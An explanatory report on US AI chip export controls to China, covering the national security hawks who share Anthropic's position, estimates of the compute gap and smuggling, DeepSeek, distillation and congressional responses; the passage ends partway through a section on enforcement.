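# US national security hawks who share Anthropic's position on chip export controls and a democratic lead in AI

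## Who these hawks are and what they agree on with Anthropic

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The restrictions have supporters in both parties, many of them China hawks, who treat China's government as a strategic rival and want to constrain it, in this case by limiting its access to technology. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, also wants tight controls on chips. It wants to preserve a democratic lead, meaning the time, usually counted in months, by which the best AI models of the US and its allies are ahead of China's. Anthropic grew out of worries about the dangers of AI, while the hawks worry mostly about China.

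### The chips and the rules

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres and call the resulting capacity compute. American companies design nearly all AI chips, and Nvidia leads by a wide margin. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, though some production has moved to the US. The factories need machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. People in this debate call such a stage a chokepoint, because few firms control it and a rival cannot quickly replace them. Two former White House officials, Chhabra (2025) in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* and Finer (2026) in *Written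 Statement of Jon Finer*, gave Congress much the same account of this supply chain.

Export controls work mainly through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need one, and a company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must apply. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia cannot avoid them by manufacturing in Taiwan. Three Nvidia products come up often: from least to most powerful, the H20 (which the company designed to fall within earlier limits on sales to China), the H200, and the Blackwell line.

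The first Trump administration started the policy by pressing the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended it to advanced chips and a much wider range of tools. Its last big step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration also reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 chip. It stopped sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then let them resume in July.

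On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government, JD Supra reported. Commerce issued the rule to carry this out on 13 January 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), and it took effect two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It limits the chips' memory speed and sets a ceiling of 21,000 on their "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Sellers must certify that exports will not delay American orders and that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what they ship to US customers.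 An independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that selling the H200 under these conditions would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"](Bureau of Industry and Security).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and stressed that Blackwell chips were still not for sale to China, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. In the week of the rule, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company then stopped and gave no reason. On 19 November, another BIS rule took effect, aimed at Chinese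 companies that rent American chips in other countries.

### The Amodei–Pottinger article

The best-known joint statement of the two camps is *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), which The Wall Street Journal published on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Matt Pottinger was Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021 and chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They call AI probably "the most powerful and strategic technology in history" and expect models by 2027 to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Such models, they write, could do work that takes people months or years, from curing diseases to designing weapons. They argue that whoever builds them first will gain a strategic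 advantage, and that if the US fails, China is most likely to get there first.

Next comes timing, and I think most of the case hangs on it.

Amodei and Pottinger write that whoever advances most in the next four years will be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI "will likely compound on one another". Export controls only delay a rival, which can eventually build its own chips. A delay of a few years matters a lot if early gains compound, and much less if a follower can cheaply copy the leader. The article gives no evidence that gains compound and no reason for choosing four years, the length of a presidential term. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, explained a year later why gains would compound. He said that AI helps to improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast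 Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

Amodei and Pottinger argue that the controls were working, citing the head of a leading Chinese AI firm who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. His statement is suggestive, though an executive whose company is behind has his own reasons to blame an embargo. They also write that Chinese interests get around the controls by setting up shell companies, which open data centres in countries that can still import American chips. Chinese developers then train their models in those data centres.

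They propose that data centres in countries that China might use this way should get American chips only if the centres meet security standards that outsiders can verify and promise not to help China's AI efforts. They also want the government to track AI hardware after export, and the largest and most critical data centres to stay in the US and its closest partners. The AI Diffusion Rule, which came out later that month, took a similar approach to third countries, but the Trump administration dropped it, and almost two years passed before BIS wrote its rule on rented chips.

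Sceptics said that foreign buyers would switch to Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger answered that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, were substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and that there was no noteworthy cluster of them outside China. If Huawei could not meet demand at home, it was in no position to export. They also quoted the chief executive of ASML, who expected the limits on tool exports to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chipmaking. This was a reasonable answer in January 2025, but it needs checking each year as Chinese production grows.

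The rest of the article is about domestic measures: more energy for data centres, less regulation, and more AI in government. It calls on the administration, in one sentence, to assess the national security threats that AI systems pose. It does not argue that a lead would make AI development safer, which is the part of Anthropic's position that the hawks have least reason to share.

Anthropic has since become more specific. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He asked for a ban on H200-class chips from any manufacturer, country-wide limits on chipmaking tools, and an end to Chinese companies' remote access to compute and the best American models. He compared loosening chip controls to letting China into the World Trade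 Organization, a comparison few hawks would dispute.

### The supporters

Former officials supply much of the expertise. Pottinger told Mast's committee in January 2026 that selling the H200 to China was a "wrong path". David Feith, who worked on Asia and technology for Trump in both terms, belongs to the same Republican group. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), McGuire welcomes the November rule but points out that American companies may still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms located inside the US.

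Jon Finer, who was Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, agrees with the hawks on chips but would probably not call himself one. He began his career as a journalist in Hong Kong, where he worked down the hall from Pottinger. He wants to keep the controls, strengthen them over time and refuse to trade them away in tariff talks. But he told the same committee that this was "not a call for zero-sum competition or for wholesale decoupling", and he mentioned global problems on which the US and China need to work together.

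Prominent analysts include several at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (January 2025) recommended cutting red tape at home, tightening security at data centres and keeping China from fully closing the gap in capability. Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS made a similar case in TIME and warned that China was covertly getting around export controls. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, have estimated how far chip sales would shrink America's advantage in compute.

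In Congress, Mast wants lawmakers to review sales of advanced chips as they already review sales of fighter jets and missiles. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected when H20 sales resumed. Two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Jim Banks, have sponsored bills to tighten the controls. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has different motives. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, she accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her complaint is at least as much about corporate power as about China, and "hawk" fits her poorly too.

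Support is broad but not universal. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, said he was glad that China could buy the H200, because sales keep American technology the world's standard. The administration's reasoning is similar.

### Ties to Anthropic, and whether they matter

Some of the people who built or promoted the controls now work at Anthropic. The clearest example is Chhabra, who now argues for the controls on the company's behalf. He worked at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025 and led the development of US export control policy there, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.

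Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five members can choose and remove some of the company's directors, and in time a majority of them, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic said when it announced Fontaine's appointment to the trust that trustees hold no financial stake in the company. CNAS and IFP also have a looser link to Anthropic through funding. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded both, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

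Critics draw two conclusions from this, one of them partisan. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a RealClearPolicy opinion article, names Chhabra and quotes a former Trump official who reportedly called Anthropic a "safe haven for Biden officials" opposed to the president's AI policy. Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* reported that the hires aggravated Trump officials who work on AI.

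The other conclusion is that Anthropic's motive is commercial. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists export controls among several Amodei proposals that would conveniently hurt his competitors. The controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors by limiting their compute, and American companies can buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. The article also says the controls backfired because Beijing responded by investing billions in its own chip industry. Finer, however, says he knows of no evidence that China would slow that effort if it could buy more American chips.

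Anthropic's reply is that the policy has cost it business. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude anywhere in the world, and Chhabra described this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. That is the company's own account, and the ban also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude. A year later Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, because it was lobbying against three export-control bills, as Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported. OpenAI and Google are members of that association. Both compete with Chinese developers and would gain from the bills in the same way, so a commercial motive alone does not explain why Anthropic broke ranks. (Google also sells access to its own AI chips, which complicates the comparison.)

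The order of events also helps Anthropic, because Chhabra worked on export controls before the company hired him, and CNAS published its recommendations months before Fontaine became a trustee. Chhabra has also criticized the Biden administration, his former employer, telling senators that it had not been decisive or quick enough.

Heritage Action and American Compass, both conservative groups, back the same three bills. Their support is better evidence because they have no obvious reason to do Anthropic a favour. Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, complained at the January 2026 hearing that business executives who put short-term profit over the national interest had reshaped US policy. He meant the sellers of chips, who have their own financial interest, worth $2.4 billion a quarter.

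## Why they see computing power as the decisive advantage

The hawks' case for chip controls treats compute as a chokepoint. It has four steps:

1. The best AI models need vast amounts of compute, and the amount keeps growing.
2. The US and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them.
3. China cannot soon replace either.
4. So keeping chips from China slows its AI.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that the best models need a lot of compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire writes that the compute behind a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. Developers also need compute beyond those runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training or running the models it released.

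Compute is also where China is weakest. Chhabra told senators that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, but meaningfully lagged only on compute. Chip controls would matter less if China were also short of engineers or electricity.

### How far behind China's chips are

Pottinger made the fullest version of the case to Mast's committee on 14 January 2026, the day after Commerce issued the H200 rule. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he attacked three "myths": that China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind, that America can get China "addicted" to its technology, and that America has already lost.

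In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to China being "nanoseconds behind America". Pottinger replied by citing Chinese lab leaders, who had spoken four days before the hearing at a summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, thought the gap with the US might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, called production capacity the main bottleneck. Their remarks carry some weight even though executives like to blame an embargo, because the three work for competing companies and Beijing's spending fits what they said. Pottinger put that spending at nearly $70 billion in new chip subsidies in December 2025, on top of an estimated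 $145 billion since 2014.

Pottinger relied on McGuire for the size of the gap between American and Huawei chips. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plan showed that its 2026 chips would score lower than the Ascend 910C it already sold, and it included no chip that would beat Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

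Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire tested this by doubling the highest public estimates of Huawei's output. Even then, Huawei would produce about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

These are forecasts based on companies' plans, and the 17 is probably somewhat high. McGuire uses "total processing performance", the score in the export rules, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) warns that this score can mislead when the chips come from different generations. Still, the plans have proved accurate so far. In June, Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that Huawei's newest chip, launched three months earlier, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

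China's difficulty is in manufacturing. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot move past a generation of technology that Nvidia moved beyond after 2020. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of the AI chips made for Huawei are usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. China also makes very little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. IFP expected China's 2026 output of this memory to be enough for about 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained a processor from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

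The claim that China cannot soon replace American chips looks strong, but it depends partly on policy. IFP's forecasts assume that the US and its allies keep and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools. At the time, most Chinese buyers could still get some older Dutch lithography machines good enough for making AI processors. Feith thinks these tools may be the most important export-control issue of all, because chips give China compute today, while tools let it make its own chips later.

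### What chip sales would change

To estimate the effect of chip sales, IFP's analysts count everything in units of the B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, and they count only chips made in 2026. Their October 2025 paper has three main inputs:

- American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s.
- If China gets none of these, US buyers take 75% and partner countries take the rest.
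- China will make the equivalent of 167,000. This is the average of two estimates for Huawei (62,000 and 160,000), plus half as much again for other Chinese firms.

The US share is then 6.89 million × 0.75, or about 5.17 million. Dividing by 167,000 gives an advantage of about 31 to 1.

This ratio is fragile because China's own output is so small. If smugglers brought in 4% of American production, the equivalent of about 276,000 B300s, China's total would rise to 443,000 and the advantage would drop from 31 times to about 12.

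The December paper on the H200 replaced the figure of 31 with a range of 21 to 49. The top of the range assumes that developers learn to use Blackwell chips' four-bit arithmetic at scale. Calculating with such short numbers is faster but less accurate, and H200s don't support it. H200s also give about 70% as much training compute per dollar as B300s, so the same Chinese budget buys less. With these adjustments, IFP found that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. (The body of the paper gives 1.3 as the lowest figure.) The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many chips China would buy. The low end assumes an extreme case in which the whole American chip industry, not just Nvidia, sells to China.

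The January 2026 rule capped H200 exports to China at 50% of the number sold to Americans. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85% of them to Americans, which put the cap at around 850,000. A similar AMD chip brought the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. They expected China to make the equivalent of about 390,000 itself in 2026, though they called that figure very uncertain. They also conceded that the American lead will still grow if American compute keeps tripling each year while exports stay fixed.

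The 900,000 figure was a fair reading of what the rule allowed, but actual sales were far smaller. Feith reported that China had received no H200s by April 2026. The $2.4 billion of chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October would be roughly 44,000 to 60,000 H200s at the prices IFP reports for 2025.

The H20 is a harder case for the hawks because it is slow at training models. Nvidia had cut its processing speed but left its memory fast. Running a model, which engineers call inference, depends mostly on memory speed, since the chip has to read through the model again for each piece of text it produces. The H20 is therefore about 20% faster at inference than the H100, which the US had banned.

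IFP argued in early 2025 that this made the H20 dangerous, because developers had begun using inference to build models. They use existing models to write training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the ones that work, so most of the computing goes into producing attempts. Newer models also give better answers when they compute for longer. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which would have more than doubled China's stock of them. IFP wanted BIS to block the orders and control chips by memory speed as well.

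### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, think that selling chips protects America's position. As Wang and Delach summarise their case in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, sales of older chips bring in money for Nvidia and the US government, and they keep Chinese developers on American technology. The second effect comes mostly from software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a system called CUDA, and a company that has written all its code for CUDA would have to spend a lot of money to switch to Huawei. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected market whose customers will pay for its next chips and help fix its software.

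The hawks' main reply is that Huawei already can't meet demand for its chips. IFP argues that if Huawei sells every chip it makes, an American chip adds to China's compute and does not displace a Huawei chip. Beijing can also guarantee demand by ordering companies to buy from Huawei. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that the purpose of importing technology "is to catch up better". Feith added that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it.

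IFP concedes that a complete ban might send Huawei's chips to China's best engineers, who would do the most to improve Huawei's software. But even without a complete ban, the Chinese authorities had already made DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI labs, work with Huawei, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result.

Chinese commentators disagree about whether China should buy H200s. Supporters say that a shortage of compute is holding back Chinese AI and that domestic chips are not ready. Opponents say that Washington can cut off supply at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. They also worry that H200s could contain hidden security flaws, take customers from Chinese chipmakers and lock buyers into CUDA. Wang and Delach find that the most authoritative commentary tends to favour independence. Even so, Beijing had approved 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and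 ByteDance by early 2026, although the companies had not yet placed orders.

The fear of CUDA suggests that Huang and Sacks are right about how dependence works, but also that Beijing will not let dependence go very far. This is a problem for the hawks too, because if Beijing limits purchases, allowing sales does less damage than the larger forecasts imply. Their argument is strongest if Beijing imports just enough chips to fill the gap until Huawei is ready, which is roughly the policy Wei described.

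### DeepSeek

DeepSeek seemed to challenge the view that compute decides who leads in AI, because it got near the front despite being short of good chips. In December 2024 it released its V3 model, which came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek said the training run cost $5.6 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons step by step before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% because investors feared that good AI might need far fewer chips than expected.

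Amodei replied within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he argued that the result was close to what one should expect. Better methods had been cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability to about a quarter each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models it was compared with, a gap he estimated as equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. A model of its quality should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models of a year earlier, and DeepSeek's savings were no larger than that. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions.

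He also pointed out that the $5.6 million covered one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Lower costs do not reduce demand for compute, because developers spend the savings on training better models. On this view, the controls could work even if tens of thousands of chips got through, as long as they stopped the millions that he expected the most powerful systems to need in 2026 or 2027.

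Amodei put V3 level with American models seven to ten months older. This seems about right, since SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, scored V3 at 94.1 on a set of benchmarks and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, at 95.5. A critical post on the developer site Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objected that the version of Claude he called better at coding was a more recent update, which would make the gap smaller.

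IFP found that most of DeepSeek's chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold to China legally before the US restricted them. This suggests that slow rulemaking was a bigger problem than weak enforcement. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. In April 2025, however, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the company used tens of thousands of restricted chips, had probably copied American models, and sent Americans' data to China.

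Amodei's argument about costs holds up well. He also thought R1 had caught up so quickly because reasoning models were new and still cheap to improve, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. There is now enough evidence to check that prediction.

### The gap between models in late 2026

In July 2026 Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that the US led China by six to nine months on average (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download, 93 days behind. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

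These figures measure different things. Raschka counts how long an open-weight model took to match a score the best closed model had already reached, so the number jumps whenever somebody releases a strong model. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index and found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The choice of test also matters a lot. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Chhabra's longer estimate could be right if Chinese models do better on well-known tests than in ordinary work. He did not explain in his remarks how Anthropic calculates it, and the company is asking for tighter controls.

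Chhabra also said that the lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, which means prompting one AI model to produce outputs that become training data for another (Toner, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar allegation against Alibaba in June.

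The scale of the copying is fairly well documented, at least by Anthropic. Its effect on the lead is much less certain, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without it. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample, since Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own changes to the design of its models. This shows that Chinese labs do not rely on distillation alone, but a lab can innovate and copy at the same time.

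If Chhabra is right, distillation has cut the US lead by about half, and chip controls do not directly stop it. The hawks would then have to add a fifth step to their argument, that China cannot make up for missing chips by copying. Feith and Chhabra both seem to accept this, since they want action against distillation as well as tighter controls on chips.

The US lead is only a few months, despite IFP's estimate that the US has 21 to 49 times as much new compute, partly because that estimate covers chips made in 2026, while companies trained most of today's models on older ones. IFP put the American advantage in total AI supercomputing capacity in October 2025 at about five to one.

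Amodei estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. If so, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 14 months (log 5 ÷ log 4 years), or sooner if it gets more chips in the meantime. With a thirty-first of the compute, it would need about 30 months. This calculation is crude because it assumes that both sides use the same share of their compute on their best model and find better methods equally fast. But by this estimate, even a huge advantage in chips gives a lead of only one to two and a half years, so a small gap between models does not prove that chips are unimportant.

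The actual gap is shorter than 14 months, and distillation, smuggled or rented chips, and good Chinese engineering could all help explain why. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes, so it is also hard to say how much of the lead the controls have produced.

A model's test score also doesn't measure how many copies of it a country can run. With more computing power, the US can serve more customers, run more AI agents and try more research ideas at once, and these benefits could be large even if a rival's best models were equally good.

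The evidence counts against Amodei's prediction that the gap would soon widen. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds and follows open models, found it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. But the prediction may be early, because developers will train many of their 2027 models on chips made in 2026, when the American advantage in new compute was much larger. If the hawks are right, the gap should widen during 2027.

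## Smuggling, rented chips and the response in Congress

Chinese models may trail by months rather than years partly because China has more compute than licensed sales and its own factories provide. When Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026, he listed three ways around them: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. He said companies were using these to "evade or outright violate" the rules, according to Hendrix. The government can already prosecute violations, but it needs new rules to stop lawful evasion.

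### What is illegal and what is not

Sending a controlled chip on to China without a licence breaks US rules even if the original sale to another country was lawful. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) retells a case that The Information, a technology news site, pieced together from interviews and procurement documents. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company, which takes only hours or days to set up and costs a few thousand dollars.

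With remote access, a Chinese developer rents capacity in a data centre abroad and gets back the results, so the chip never enters China. This was broadly lawful for most of the period since 2022 because the controls covered shipping chips, not selling time on them. Scott said that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts some of this remote access.

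Not all supporters of controls object to renting chips. Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim, who both study compute policy, wrote *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. Renting has an advantage over selling because a data centre can cut off a customer's access, which is not possible with chips that have been sold. This only helps if somebody knows who the customer is and is willing to cut them off.

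The other legal gap is in chipmaking tools. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers need permission from their own governments, whose rules are looser than American rules in some respects. The Dutch company ASML can therefore sell or service some machines in China that an American competitor could not.

### How many chips smugglers move

Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Tim Fist, of IFP, made the best-known estimates of chip smuggling into China in two working papers for CNAS. In October 2023 they guessed that smugglers were moving hundreds of chips into China that year, perhaps low thousands. They gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would get through in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. In June 2025 they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had been smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

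A plausible reason for such a huge increase in one year is that the US banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy these chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules and which were only 10% to 30% slower than the chips sold elsewhere. After the ban, anyone who wanted a comparable chip had to buy it from smugglers.

The 2025 paper gives four arguments that smuggling is large, and they vary a lot in strength. One is precedent. China has often got hold of controlled American technology, and its shipments of American chips to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions. Another is incentive: of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Both arguments make smuggling likely, but neither says much about how many chips are involved. (Developers had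 bought many of the American chips behind those 22 models legally.)

The third argument relies on six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Besides the Malaysian order, they described another worth $103 million, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

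For the fourth, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-chip listings about 400. That gives a total of 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400, or roughly 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that sellers who didn't state their stock had as much as those who did, and that no two brokers were advertising the same chips. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake. However, the biggest deals are unlikely to appear on a public marketplace.

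To turn this scattered evidence into an estimate, they modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers and forward them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and re-export some of them. Each route is broken into factors, such as the number of front companies, the size of their orders and the share that goes to China. A computer picks a random value for each factor from a plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The researchers then weight the totals by how likely they think each route is.

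The range is so wide because errors in the factors multiply. If three factors could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. The median of 140,000 means only that half of the simulated totals fell below it, and it depends on the ranges the authors chose. The paper says in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips and in another that this is more likely than not, which fits the model better.

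The three cases above total $613 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, that is about 12,000 chips, which is close to the bottom of the estimated range. So most of the median estimate is smuggling that nobody had documented.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%. Nvidia legally shipped a million H20s that year. TSMC had also made two to three million processors for Huawei, enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910Cs if each chip uses two and a quarter are lost in packaging. The US was investigating TSMC over this. Banning the H20 earlier, or keeping Huawei out of TSMC's factories, would therefore have limited China's supply more than stopping all smuggling in 2024. But smuggling matters more when those other sources shrink, as IFP's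 example of a 4% leak shows.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

Court cases give firmer evidence than marketplace listings, but they cover only the smugglers who got caught. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. If prosecutors prove the charges and most of the servers reached China, this scheme alone would account for tens of thousands of chips, and the median would look much more reasonable.

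US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed's resistance was a good reason to stop selling to it, but is far from proof that it diverted chips. If the suspicions are right, Megaspeed would be an example of the cloud-company route in Grunewald and Fist's model.

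The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He left his post, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Huang says he does not believe the executive is a Chinese asset. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he apologized at the hearing for falling short of Nvidia's standards.

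Huang testified, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Nvidia had long denied this. Huang maintained that the company had complied with the rules, saying it sells to computer makers and can't control where their products end up. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

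Huang's admission settles whether smuggling happens, which few people outside Nvidia still doubted. It doesn't help with the quantity.

### Bad rules or weak enforcement?

Critics see all this leakage as proof that the controls cannot work. Chips are small and valuable, the supply chain has many layers, and China's government does not want to stop the trade. The hawks reply that the US has barely tried to enforce the rules.

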